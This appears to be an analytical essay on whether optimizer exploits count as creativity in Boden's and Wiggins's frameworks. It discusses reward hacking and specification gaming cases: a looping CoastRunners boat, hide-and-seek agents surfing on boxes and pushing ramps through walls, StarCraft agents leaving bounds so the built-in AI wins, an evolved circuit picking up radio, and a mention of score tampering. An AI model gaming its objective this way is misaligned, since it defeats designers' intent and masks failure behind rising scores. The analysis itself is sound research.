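All three score above 0.5 when judged by the objective, so the aberration is perfect. Only the crawl does when judged by intent, which makes the aberration productive. Without the crawl, the aberration would still be perfect by the objective but pointless by intent. The two evaluations differ only in V; the animal's movements, the designer's rules and the search are the same.

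Aberration alone therefore doesn't identify exploits. The crawl and the topple both lie outside the space, but the crawl is a discovery because the designer had not thought of it and would be glad to have it. Neither N nor the objective distinguishes them, since the objective rates both highly. We can use the framework to classify a result as an exploit only after someone has chosen V, and deciding whose V to use raises the same dispute about value.

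The choice of V also affects what the designer does next. If she follows Wiggins's advice with V by objective, she would widen her idea of walking to include falling over and sliding on a bug. With V by intent, she would accept the crawl and try to stop the search from producing the falling and sliding. Wiggins leaves it to the creative agent's audience to judge an aberrant concept, so he does not assume that the system's own evaluation must be right.

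Ritchie draws a similar distinction between internal and external assessment. An internal assessment uses the system's own N and V, while an external one uses independent measures such as human judgements. For an optimizer, the objective is the natural internal V, and designer intent is one possible external V. Ritchie also proposes measuring the proportion of untypical results that are of good quality, which avoids sorting aberrations into three types. In the example, this proportion is 3/3 by the objective but 1/3 by intent.

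A proportion of this kind still needs thresholds, and changing them can change the verdicts. If β rises to 0.75, the crawl no longer counts as valuable under either V, so the aberration becomes merely productive by the objective and pointless by intent. If β stays at 0.5 but α falls to 0.25, the crawl counts as walking, and only the topple and the glide remain aberrant. Lahikainen and colleagues acknowledge that sharp sets like these fit poorly with Boden's view that creativity is a matter of degree.

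None of the three kinds of uninspiration occurs in the original example, because the search reaches the gallop, which is acceptable and valuable under either V. Two small changes produce them. Suppose first that the search reaches only the shuffle, the topple and the glide. It has then found two gaits that are excellent by the objective, but none that is valuable by intent. This is generative uninspiration, because the gallop was in the space and the search did not reach it. An engineer watching the score would still see a success.

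If the search can again reach all five gaits but β is raised to 0.65, the gallop's score of 0.6 by the objective is too low. None of the gaits that the designer would call walking is then valuable by the objective, which is conceptual uninspiration by the objective, while all three aberrant gaits still pass. By intent, the gallop is still valuable, at 0.8. A designer who noticed this before running the search would have good reason to expect trouble, because only gaits she did not regard as walking could score high enough.

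### Changing the rules or the search

Reaching a concept outside the space doesn't change the space. The topple is aberrant because its rating under N is 0.2, and producing it doesn't change that rating. Transformation happens one level up, where a second system searches possible triples (N, V, Q) as the first searches gaits. Ritchie counts a move from one triple to another as a transformation if N changes. Wiggins also includes changes to Q, since a new search method can let a creator reach concepts it couldn't before, but he accepts that this changes the creator's technique and not the rules that define the space.

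Boden regards transformation as the most radical kind of creativity, but the formal version gives some reason to doubt this. A change to N may add just one unimportant concept to the space, while an explorer who keeps to the rules may find something that nobody else could reach. Wiggins concludes that transformation isn't innately superior when judged only by its product. He looks for the difference in the creator, who must in some sense be aware of the rules to search among alternatives to them, so a happy accident would belong in a separate category.

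Wiggins judges whether a transformation is worthwhile by keeping V fixed and asking whether the change admits new concepts that V rates highly. This was easy for benzene. For the gaits, a change to N that admitted the topple would be worthwhile if V is the objective as written, but not if V is what the designer intended.

*Overcoming Algorithmic Bias as a Measure of Computational Creativity*, by Demke and Ventura, also keeps V fixed, and its proposed test of creativity has the same difficulty. Demke and Ventura argue that a creative system must overcome a bias, as people do when they realise that a box of tacks can also hold a candle. The higher-level system must first clearly prefer a search method that finds nothing of value. It must later prefer, by the same margin, a method that does find something of value, then select that method and obtain a highly valued concept with it. The margin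 is meant to exclude systems that merely get lucky.

Suppose a system first favours a method that finds only shuffles, then abandons it for one that finds topples. The shuffle scores 0.3 on the objective and the topple 0.9, so if we judge value by the objective and the margins are large enough, the system has overcome a bias. Neither method finds anything of value when judged by intent, so by that standard the system has exchanged one uninspired method for another.

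### Markov decision processes

The gait example supplied values for N and V. A reinforcement learner has a reward and a policy instead, so anyone applying the framework to it has to decide which of its parts correspond to N, V and Q. Lahikainen and colleagues try to do this for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions.

A Markov decision process has four components, (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, s′, if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

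T_a(s, s′) = P(s′ | s, a).

These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means. R gives the reward for each move. In CoastRunners, a state would include the positions of the boat and the targets, the actions would be ways of steering, T would be the game's physics, and R would be its scoring. The agent's policy, π, is not one of the four components, so agents with different policies can act in the same process.

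The researchers first had to decide what to treat as a concept, and they listed eleven candidates. A concept might be a learning algorithm, its settings, or both together. It might be a policy, a state, an action or a reward. It might also be a state paired with an action, that pair with its reward, a transition (a state, an action and the state that follows), or a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions).

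They examined states, transitions and trajectories in detail. Learning algorithms, settings and policies seemed to them to belong to the higher level, where a system searches for ways to search. Many applications have only a few actions, which an agent would soon exhaust, and calling a reward a concept seemed unnatural to them. They chose transitions over state–action pairs because T and R both apply directly to transitions. They describe these choices as intuitive.

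### Concepts as states

If concepts are states, P contains every conceivable state of every such process. N is 1 for states in S and 0 for all others, so the conceptual space is S itself. V is the agent's estimate of a state's expected return, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and Q is one step of following the policy.

Aberration is impossible on this mapping. From any state in S, the process can only move to another state in S, because T gives probabilities to no others. Everything reachable therefore lies in S, and

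B = Reach \ C = Reach \ S = ∅.

The agent can't change the space either, because that would require changing S, which Lahikainen and colleagues assume it can't do. It can still change its policy, which transforms Q. So if the boat learns to circle the lagoon and reaches new states that it values, this counts as transformational creativity in Wiggins's wider sense. But the conceptual space stays the same, since every position the boat passes through was a state of the game from the start.

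The researchers see this as a defect, because it rules out the kind of creativity Boden considers deepest. They suggest that the conceptual space could instead be the agent's current model of the states, which the agent can revise as it learns.

### Concepts as transitions or trajectories

If concepts are transitions, N is the probability that the agent takes the action and that the world responds in the given way:

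N(s, a, s′) = π(a | s) · T_a(s, s′).

The conceptual space now contains the transitions with a probability above α, and V is the rescaled reward. An aberration is a transition that happens even though its probability is α or less. Because N depends on the policy, an agent can change the space by changing its policy enough to move a transition across the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained boat steers towards the lagoon 2 percent of the time, and that the boat gets in on 90 percent of those attempts. The probability of the transition is

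0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018.

With α at 0.05, entering the lagoon is an aberration. After training, the boat steers toward the lagoon 95 percent of the time. The probability of entering it rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so entering the lagoon is now part of the conceptual space.

If concepts are trajectories, N is the product of these probabilities along the sequence, and V is the agent's estimate of the value of the final state. In the example, a trajectory that consists only of the move into the lagoon has the same probability of 0.018. The move earns no points, so it is worthless as a transition, but it can be valuable as a trajectory if the agent has already learned that targets reappear in the lagoon. The trajectory mapping is therefore better suited to exploits that take several steps to earn a reward.

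However, the probability of a run falls with its length, even when every move is routine. A run of 50 moves, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.005 when calculated from its start. A threshold suitable for single moves would classify this run as an aberration, although nothing unusual happened in it. Lahikainen and colleagues leave the effect of the thresholds for later work.

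In both mappings, "unacceptable" means "improbable for this agent", which is very different from the gait example, where it meant breaking the designer's rules. Once the boat has learned to circle, each turn is a typical transition and so lies inside the space. Leaving the lagoon by chance and finishing the race would be the aberration for the trained boat. The mappings can describe how a learner departs from its own habits, and early in training such a departure may be how it first finds an exploit. But they can't show that an established habit violates any rule.

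### What the fixed components leave out

Lahikainen and colleagues assume that the agent can't change the states, actions, transition probabilities or reward. They let only the agent's own parts vary because they want creativity to come from the agent and not from its designer. This is reasonable, but it leaves out most of what designers do about exploits. DeepMind took some coils away from the tokamak controller, which changed the actions it could take. Sims changed what he rewarded, and the designers of the StarCraft benchmark changed what happened at the boundary. These are all changes to the problem, and the mappings describe only what an agent does within a fixed problem.

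The assumption also excludes agents that add to their own states or actions. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Gizzi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) treats such additions as central to creative problem solving. In its example, a robot must leave a room with the lights off, but the lights stay off only while something presses a switch. The robot knows how to push a box to an empty place but has no action for pressing the switch. It solves the problem by discovering that it can push the box onto the switch, which gives it a new action. Lahikainen and colleagues could accommodate this if the conceptual space were the robot's model of its world, but not if S and A are fixed and known from the start.

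An agent that tampers with the record of its own score may or may not break the assumption about reward, depending on how we define the process. If the record is part of the world the agent acts on, its contents are part of the state. The assumption then holds, because tampering is an ordinary transition and R assigns high reward to states in which the record has been altered.

Setting policies aside also has a drawback, because a policy is often the natural unit for describing an exploit. The designer in the example accepted or rejected gaits, and a gait is a way of moving from one moment to the next, not a single state. An earlier mapping by Colin and colleagues, which Lahikainen and colleagues compare with their own, treats policies as concepts. It allows a higher level to change the search and the evaluation, but it doesn't cover changes to acceptability.

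Whatever we choose as the concept, the designer's intent is missing, because none of S, A, T, R and π records it. Under the transition mapping, N comes from the agent's habits and the game's physics, and V comes from the reward, so a perfect aberration is perfect only according to the reward. To tell whether it was also an exploit, we need a second V from outside the process, like the one in the last column of the gait table.

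## Intended and implemented search spaces: is breaking the rules transformational?

A designer who accepts only the shuffle and the gallop as walking has one set of gaits in mind. Her simulator allows a larger set, because it runs the topple and the glide just as readily. The intended space is the set of candidates that the designer regards as permissible. The implemented space is the set that the code, simulator or hardware in fact allows. If D stands for the intended space and M for the implemented one, then

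M \ D

contains everything that the program permits and the designer does not. The reverse difference, D \ M, contains everything she would accept but the program can't produce, such as a gait that needs a joint her creatures lack.

Dharna and colleagues argue that M \ D is rarely empty because designers leave many constraints unwritten. People would fill these in with common sense and physical intuition, but only implemented constraints limit an agent. Most of M \ D is uninteresting behavior, such as lying still or twitching on the spot, but an optimizer finds the small part that scores well.

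Designers usually accept or reject whole behaviours, so it is natural to treat whole behaviours as the candidates in the search space. For example, each turn the CoastRunners boat made was legal, but the designers intended it to race, not to circle indefinitely.

Designers can also be wrong about M itself and believe that the program rules out a behaviour when it doesn't. OpenAI's post on a hide-and-seek experiment admits that the agents found some strategies that "we did not know our environment supported". When someone says that an exploit broke a rule, it therefore helps to ask whether the program enforced the rule, the objective penalised breaking it, or it existed only in the designers' minds.

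### Surfing on boxes and pushing ramps through walls

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team earned a reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

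After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together into a shelter and lock them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb in. The hiders soon responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the playground and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter.

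A person standing on a box can't drag it along like this, because her feet push it backwards as hard as her hands pull it forwards. In the simulator, the movement action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. The researchers' everyday understanding of movement included the rule that a body needs something to push against, but the movement code had no such condition.

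The hiders learned a different trick, according to the OpenAI team quoted by Dharna and colleagues. They pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. This time the program did contain the rule, since its walls were supposed to be solid, but it enforced the rule imperfectly when calculating contact between objects. The implemented space includes whatever a simulator's errors allow, as Sims learned from his twitching swimmers.

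In early versions, the playground had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away backwards, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The team responded by adding walls around the playground and a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10. The penalty discourages leaving but doesn't remove it from the implemented space, so an agent that could gain more than 10 by leaving would still have a reason to do so.

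Surfing may not have violated the researchers' intent. Baker and colleagues list it as the fifth of six stages of strategy. In the sixth, the hiders learn to lock every box before the seekers can use one. But Dharna and colleagues treat surfing as an exploit, because the designers had hoped for strategies that a human player might try without relying on flaws in the physics.

### Letting the built-in AI fight the battle

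The StarCraft agents that ran out of bounds and left the built-in AI to win their battles looked successful at first. In an account published by Dharna and colleagues, Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going as planned. The researchers discovered what was happening only when they looked at the agents' behaviour.

The agents had broken the rule that they should do the fighting themselves. That rule came from the benchmark's purpose, which was to study how learned agents coordinate. The software did not require it, and instead passed control to the built-in AI whenever a unit crossed the boundary. The battles still followed the ordinary rules of StarCraft. Leaving the area was also much easier to learn than commanding and coordinating individual units. The designers removed the behaviour from M by changing the boundary.

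### An oscillator that became a radio receiver

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors, because large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. He connected ten transistors through a board of computer-controlled switches and used a genetic algorithm to evolve the switch settings. The algorithm tested every candidate as a real circuit rather than in simulation.

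For any signal above 60 Hz, the fitness was

a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here *a* is the strength of the output and *f* its frequency, both averaged over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequency readings, so their ratio rewards a steady signal. The constant *k* makes a perfect match to the target worth 3 volts. Below 60 Hz, the fitness was simply *a*. Layzell rewarded the strength of the output even when it was only noise, because transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that evolution was very unlikely to hit by chance. Without that reward, evolution had nothing to improve on in his early runs.

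A calculation with invented numbers shows the loophole. A proper oscillator with a steady output of 0.1 volts at 25 kHz scores 0.1 + 3 = 3.1. Now take a circuit that amplifies a stray signal to 0.03 volts. If the signal averages 25 kHz and its lowest reading is 95 percent of its highest, the circuit scores

0.03 + 3 × 0.95 = 2.88.

The readings cover only two milliseconds, so it makes no difference to the score if the frequency wanders afterwards.

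Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. But the researchers found with an oscilloscope that some high-scoring circuits had weak outputs whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high resistance that a receiver needs.

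These circuits broke the rule that an oscillator must generate its own signal. That rule is part of the definition of an oscillator, but neither the hardware nor the fitness function enforced it. The working oscillators broke rules too, since their timing depended on properties that a conventional engineer would try to keep out of a design. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent, and some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Defying the conventions of electronics, which Layzell had deliberately set aside, therefore doesn't distinguish the exploits from the successes.

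### Walking without using the feet

A standard test for learning algorithms is to make a simulated humanoid walk forwards as fast as possible. The program usually ends a trial when the torso drops below a set height, because simulating a fallen robot wastes computing time and its thrashing obscures which earlier steps were good. Dharna and colleagues publish an account of how Batra's team removed this limit to see what would happen.

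Their algorithm looked for many different gaits, not just the fastest, and classified each by the proportion of time that each foot spent on the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The team had assumed that values near 0 were unreachable because walking requires foot contact, but the humanoid achieved them for both feet by falling over immediately and sliding along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which turned upside down and moved quickly with its feet off the ground.

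Both robots broke the rule that a walker supports itself on its feet. For the humanoid, the height limit had enforced something close to this rule until the researchers deleted it, leaving only their assumption about foot contact. They enlarged the implemented space themselves, out of curiosity about what it contained. The humanoid is therefore a doubtful example of an exploit, although Dharna and colleagues call it one.

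### Did the optimizers only explore?

The simplest description of all four cases is that they were exploratory. The programs and hardware allowed each behaviour before the search found it, and the search did not change what they allowed. The seekers could have surfed in the first game if they had happened to make the right moves.

On this view, a searcher can transform a space only by breaking a rule it has been working within. Kekulé had to give up an assumption he shared with his colleagues, that carbon atoms formed open strings. The seekers' search was never limited by an assumption that moving requires contact with the ground, so surfing was one more combination of actions for them, though a hard one to find.

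Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026), doubt that even Kekulé broke a rule. In their view, a ring was not invalid for him but so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. Their model of creativity has no rules about what belongs in a space. It has what they call a topology, which they suggest modelling as a probability,

P(r | L),

where *r* is a possible artifact and L is the record of artifacts the creator already knows. Transformation is a change from one topology to another.

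Training makes surfing much more likely, but that alone does not mean it transforms the space in this sense, because the probability depends on L and can rise without any change of topology. Seekers that have learned to climb ramps are closer to surfing than beginners are, just as someone who can boil an egg is closer to poaching one. A transformation would require a change in how earlier finds lead to later ones. Baker and colleagues used the same learning procedure throughout, so even on Luke and Cronin's account it is more natural to say that the seekers explored the space.

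The radio is harder to fit into this view because it is less clear what the fixed space was. Bird, Layzell and colleagues report in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003) that the board had about 1,500 switches. If each was either on or off, the number of possible settings was fixed at 2^1500. But what a setting did depended on the computers in the room, the building's wiring and whether anyone's hand was near the board. The programmer of a simulation has to specify how each feature of the environment affects a sensor, as Bird and Layzell point out, but nobody had done this for the laboratory.

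A defender of the exploratory view can include the whole laboratory in the implemented space. The radio was then available from the start, because the laws of physics allowed it. But no physical device could leave a space that contains everything physics allows, so it becomes trivially true that optimizers only explore. For a similar reason, Wiggins required every conceptual space to be smaller than the universe of all concepts.

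### A transformation for the designers

Boden's conceptual spaces are ways of thinking that belong to social groups, such as a school of painters or the chemists of Kekulé's time. The ideas of a simulator's designers are a way of thinking, though the simulator itself is not. If the relevant space is the designers', an exploit may transform it by changing what they think is possible.

Boden associates transformation with astonishment at an idea that had seemed impossible. Some of the researchers' reactions fit this description. Batra's team had thought that a foot contact of zero made no sense, and Baker and colleagues had thought that the game was over once the hiders locked the ramps away.

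But learning that something can happen is different from accepting it. With benzene, chemists learned that carbon atoms could form a ring and then accepted rings as proper molecules. The StarCraft designers learned that units could leave the area of control, but they didn't change their idea of what the agents should be doing, and they closed the boundary. Their discovery resembles finding a side road that had always been on the map, which is how Boden pictures exploration.

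Bird and Layzell drew a much larger conclusion. They argued that evolution had built a new kind of sensor out of parts meant for something else, much as the small bones of the mammalian ear came from jaw bones, which had earlier supported gills. As far as they knew, only one earlier device had acquired a sensor this way. They also argued from the radio that simulations, which most researchers on the evolution of sensors relied on, can't in practice reproduce this process. Of the four cases, this one is the most likely to have changed how a group of researchers thought about their subject.

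A critic may object that these changes are far too small to compare with the founding of aromatic chemistry. Boden would probably agree, since she counts small tweaks to the rules as exploration. Luke and Cronin would disagree, because they think transformation happens all the time in ordinary life, for example when someone tells a beginner at golf to hold the club as if it were a bird.

A more serious problem is that the optimizer did not do the transforming. Luke and Cronin distinguish sharing an artifact from sharing a new way of looking at a problem. A video of a seeker on a box is an artifact, and the researchers worked out for themselves what it implied about their simulator. Layzell might also have learned from a well-timed power cut that his circuits depended on their surroundings, but nobody would call the power cut creative. "Transformational for the designers" therefore describes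 what happened to them and leaves open how creative the optimizer was.

### Searches that change themselves

On a stricter view, a search is transformational only if it alters its own representation, rules or evaluation. This follows naturally from Wiggins's account of transformation as exploration one level up, a level that an ordinary optimizer lacks.

Some programs do have one. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, describe a system that designs spaceships for arcade games in two alternating phases. In the exploration phase, it searches for ships that differ as much as possible from one another. In the transformation phase, a neural network learns to summarise the ships it has found as short lists of numbers, and the distance between these lists becomes the new measure of difference. If q_n(i) is the *n*th of the N numbers for ship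 *i*, the ship's novelty is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours, μ_1 to μ_k:

ρ(i) = (1/k) Σ_m √( Σ_n [q_n(i) − q_n(μ_m)]² ).

Retraining the network changes the numbers, so the same ship may count as novel in one phase and ordinary in the next. The requirements for an acceptable ship stay the same throughout. Its pixels must all be connected, and it must fill at least half the height and width of the image.

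The system therefore changes how it searches and how it ranks ships, but not which ships it accepts. Liapis and colleagues grant that the earlier phases could in principle have produced every ship that the later ones find, although this was very unlikely. They conclude that exploratory and transformational creativity differ in degree, not in kind. Similarly, a painter may never produce a certain picture either because the rules of her style forbid it or because she always uses the same technique.

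The hide-and-seek experiment gives this view some support. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of experience the agents gathered before each update to their networks. With the two smallest batches, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps away, although the simulator allowed it. The small batches had the same effect as a rule against locking ramps. Still, the difference between unlikely and impossible matters to anyone who plans to train for longer. Surfing was unlikely but possible, and it appeared after 380 million games. No amount of training would have produced it if the simulator had ruled it out.

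*Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese, 2025) studies a simpler search that changes itself. A Hopfield network is a set of connected units that settles into a stable state, like a ball rolling into a valley. Normally the landscape is fixed, so the valley the network reaches depends on where it starts. In the paper's version, the network adjusts its connections as it learns, which deepens and widens some valleys until only one remains. That valley need not be the lowest one in the original landscape. A search that revises its own standard can therefore settle on an option that the original standard would rank below another.

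None of the four optimizers revised itself in either of these ways. Layzell's fitness function and the rewards in StarCraft and hide-and-seek stayed the same. Batra's algorithm worked without the height limit only because people had removed it. Hide-and-seek comes closest, because each team's learning changed which of the other team's strategies were worth using. Surfing was of little use to the seekers until the hiders began locking the ramps away. But this happens in any contest, as when a chess player has to change her play because her opponent has learned a new defence, and the rules and aim stay the same.

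In these projects, people carried out the search among rules. OpenAI's researchers fenced in the playground after the hiders ran away, and the StarCraft designers rewrote the boundary. If we treat the researchers and their optimizer as one system, that system transformed its own space, and the exploits helped to show which rules needed changing. Luke and Cronin give a reason not to treat this as just more exploration, since they expect a search among ways of seeing a problem to be much slower than a search for solutions and to have a different objective. The hiders only had to stay out of sight, but the researchers wanted a game that would keep producing interesting strategies.

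### The four cases under each view

| Case | Exploration of a fixed space | Transformation for the designers | Transformation by the search itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing and ramp removal | Yes: the simulator allowed both from the first game | Partly: the team learned what its simulator allowed, and it counted surfing as a stage of play | No, although each team's learning changed which strategies worked for the other |
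| StarCraft handoff | Yes: the software already passed control to the built-in AI | Hardly: the designers closed the boundary and kept their idea of the task | No |
| Evolved radio | Yes, if the space includes the laboratory | Yes: the researchers drew new conclusions about how sensors can evolve | Disputed: the algorithm stayed the same, but the circuit gained a sensor |
| Walkers with almost no foot contact | Yes, though for the humanoid only after people removed the height limit | Yes for the humanoid, whose designers had thought it impossible | No: people changed the humanoid's rules |

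The verdicts in each row depend on whose space we consider, which illustrates a complaint in *The transformational creativity hypothesis* (Ritchie, 2006). Ritchie asked how anyone could test the claim that the highest form of creativity comes from transforming a conceptual space. He concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague to support claims that evidence could refute, though he did not think this prevented anyone from writing creative programs. Someone can count the radio as transformational by choosing the designers' space, or deny it by choosing the switch settings, and no further measurement of the circuit would settle which is right.

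Designers could remove some of this freedom by writing down, before training starts, what they think the program allows. Baker and colleagues made an informal prediction of this kind when they believed that locking the ramps would be the last stage. A written list would show whether an exploit had changed the designers' beliefs. But testing the hypothesis would also require a measure of the exploit's creativity that didn't depend on whether it was transformational.

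### Combining old parts or gaining new ones

Boden's remaining kind of creativity, combinatorial creativity, joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Box surfing is a good candidate, because the seekers had already learned to use ramps and move boxes, and surfing combined these skills. The StarCraft handoff may be a better one. Luke and Cronin describe combinatorial creativity as joining concepts from different and often unrelated domains, and the handoff joined two programs written for different purposes, one to train agents and the other to entertain players.

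An exploit can be both combinatorial and exploratory, however. A reinforcement learner explores by putting known actions together in new sequences, so most of what it finds will be combinatorial in this loose sense. Boden's newt cartoon worked because readers could see the connection between the mayor and the animal. As far as anyone knows, the StarCraft agents joined two programs without representing either as a program. If combinatorial creativity requires some grasp of the ideas being joined, none of these exploits clearly qualifies.

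Researchers who study how evolution keeps producing new things make a similar distinction but put the boundary elsewhere. Bird and colleagues use Peter Cariani's classification, which depends on a system's primitives, the basic parts it can't build from anything simpler. A system shows combinatorial emergence if it combines a fixed set of primitives in new ways, as a writer makes new words from the same alphabet. It shows creative emergence if it gains new primitives, as animals did when they evolved colour vision.

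Bird and colleagues hold that evolution inside a simulation of this kind can produce only combinatorial emergence, because the programmer has fixed the primitives in advance. By this test, the hide-and-seek, StarCraft and simulated humanoid cases are all combinatorial. The radio goes beyond that, because the circuit came to respond to radio waves although nobody had given it a sensor for them.

Bird and Layzell had in mind an earlier device, which the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He passed a current between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, which made threads of iron grow between them. When the system behaved as he wanted, he rewarded it with more current so that it could grow further. In about half a day, he trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, although he had not designed any part of it to detect sound. Like the radio, it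 was a physical device made of parts that had no fixed function and were sensitive to many features of their surroundings.

An advantage of Cariani's classification is that it depends on how a system is built, not on how surprised anyone was. But designers can fix the primitives in advance without foreseeing everything those primitives can do. OpenAI's programmers wrote the code that applied a force to an agent in mid-air, and surfing still surprised them. It is also debatable whether the radio gained a new primitive, because the tracks and the switch were on the board from the beginning and only their function was new. Bird and colleagues say that researchers have not settled whether a purely computational process can generate new primitives.

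### Is exploration creative enough?

If exploits are exploratory, they may seem to be a lesser kind of creativity, or not creative at all. Luke and Cronin take the second view. They argue that models of exploratory creativity are mostly search and optimization, which engineers have studied for over a century, and that exploratory creativity is "just exploration" even in people. They want researchers to focus on transformation instead. They found that only 37 of the 755 papers in one conference series on computational creativity between 2010 and 2025 discussed transformational creativity more than in passing.

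Boden's theory doesn't require creative ideas to be transformational. According to the lecture slide *Difficulties with Boden's distinction*, she proposed transformation to explain radically original ideas, not to define creativity, though people have come to treat it as her definition. An exploit that leaves every rule in place can therefore still be creative in her sense if it is new, surprising and valuable.

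Luke and Cronin's case also depends on what they want from the concept, which is ideas that will lead to better algorithms. They are probably right that an engineer learns little from hearing that a search algorithm is creative. They suspect that people need transformation mainly because limited memory and fixed assumptions leave them stuck, and they concede that computers may need it less if they don't share these limits. The seekers, for example, didn't have to look at the problem in a new way to reach a strategy that had not occurred to their designers.

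But the street artist who finds a better way to draw a smile is also exploring within a style that always allowed it. Anyone who calls her creative but not the seekers needs some other reason, perhaps that she, unlike them, understands what she has found.

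## Can novelty and surprise scores tell an exploit from a discovery?

A program can score novelty and surprise without knowing what its designers wanted, by comparing a new result with earlier ones or with a prediction. Value is harder to score, because somebody has to say what the result is for. A discovery is unanticipated by definition and an exploit usually is too, so there is little reason to expect their novelty and surprise scores to differ. If exploits reliably scored higher, designers could use the scores to flag them, and it would matter less that designers can't write down everything they want. However, the measures differ in whose expectations they use, and in a few settings this makes one of them useful for finding exploits.

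### Distance from earlier results

Novelty Search, an algorithm by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, rewards an optimizer for doing something it has not done before. It uses the same formula as Liapis and colleagues used for their spaceships, the average distance from the *k* most similar results found so far. The score therefore depends on the optimizer's past results and not on anyone's expectations, except that the designers usually choose which numbers describe each behaviour.

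The choice of what to record can matter a great deal. According to Dharna and colleagues, Batra's team based its humanoid experiment on Novelty Search because a behaviour with a low score may lead to a better one. For each gait, the team recorded only the proportion of time each foot touched the ground. Suppose the record contains only an ordinary walk at (0.5, 0.5), and *k* is 1. Sliding on the hips, at (0, 0), and skating without lifting either foot, at (1, 1), are both about 0.71 away from the walk. They are therefore equally novel, although a designer might welcome the skating and reject the sliding. Also recording how long the hips touch the ground would separate the two gaits, but the designer would have to anticipate the need for that measurement.

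### Improbability and changes of belief

Surprisal measures how improbable a result was. If a model gives the result *x* a probability of P(x), its surprisal in bits is

−log₂ P(x).

A fair coin that lands heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have 10 bits. Surprisal depends on which person or model supplies the probability. If it comes from the agent's policy, surprisal measures how unusual a move is for that agent. In the earlier boat example, training lowered the surprisal of entering the lagoon from 5.8 bits to about 0.2. Designers could supply the probabilities instead, and surprisal would then measure how unlikely they thought the result was.

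Surprisal can be high for things that nobody finds interesting. Any particular frame of static on an untuned television is extremely improbable, yet a viewer learns nothing from it. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, who wanted to predict where people look when they watch a video, proposed a measure in 2005 that avoids this. Bayesian surprise is the amount by which some data D change an observer's beliefs about a set of hypotheses H:

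S(D) = Σ_H P(H | D) · log₂ [P(H | D) / P(H)].

P(H) is the observer's belief in a hypothesis H before seeing the data D (the prior), and P(H | D) is the belief afterwards (the posterior). The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. It is zero if the data change none of the observer's beliefs, as when a viewer already knows she is watching static.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that searches for scientific hypotheses and uses Bayesian surprise as its reward. The system asks a language model *n* times whether a hypothesis is true, shows it the results of a test on real data, and asks again. If *k* of the first *n* answers are "true", the estimated prior is a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. For example, two "true" answers out of ten give a mean of 3/12, or 0.25. The reward depends on how far the test results move this estimate.

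The expectations here are a language model's, which may not match a specialist's. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that they are static, because the system judges every hypothesis against the model's initial beliefs and ignores what the search has found since. A discovery may therefore earn a high reward even if an earlier one made it predictable.

### The same surprise from a bug and a better gait

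Suppose a designer is evolving simulated animals. She gives a probability of 0.95 to "the simulator is sound" and 0.05 to "it has a bug". One animal then reaches a speed that she would expect with probability 0.001 if the simulator is sound and 0.2 if it has a bug. By Bayes' rule, her belief in a bug becomes

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.01 / 0.01095 ≈ 0.91.

The Bayesian surprise is

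0.913 · log₂(0.913 / 0.05) + 0.087 · log₂(0.087 / 0.95) ≈ 3.8 − 0.3 = 3.5 bits.

Suppose another designer trusts her simulator completely but is less sure about gaits. She gives a probability of 0.95 to "known gaits are best" and 0.05 to "a better gait exists", then sees a speed with the same two likelihoods as before. Her belief in a better gait rises to 0.91, and the Bayesian surprise is again 3.5 bits. The surprisal is also the same, at −log₂ 0.01095, or about 6.5 bits.

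The first designer has probably found an exploit and the second has probably made a discovery, but both scores are the same in the two cases. The formulas use only the probabilities of the hypotheses, not their content. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at which hypothesis became more probable.

A single designer could consider all these possibilities at once. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.9 to the simulator being sound and known gaits being best, 0.05 to a bug and 0.05 to a better gait. If a bug and a better gait would each produce the speed with probability 0.2, her belief in each rises to about 0.48. She now has good reason to think something unusual has happened, but no more reason than before to prefer one explanation to the other.

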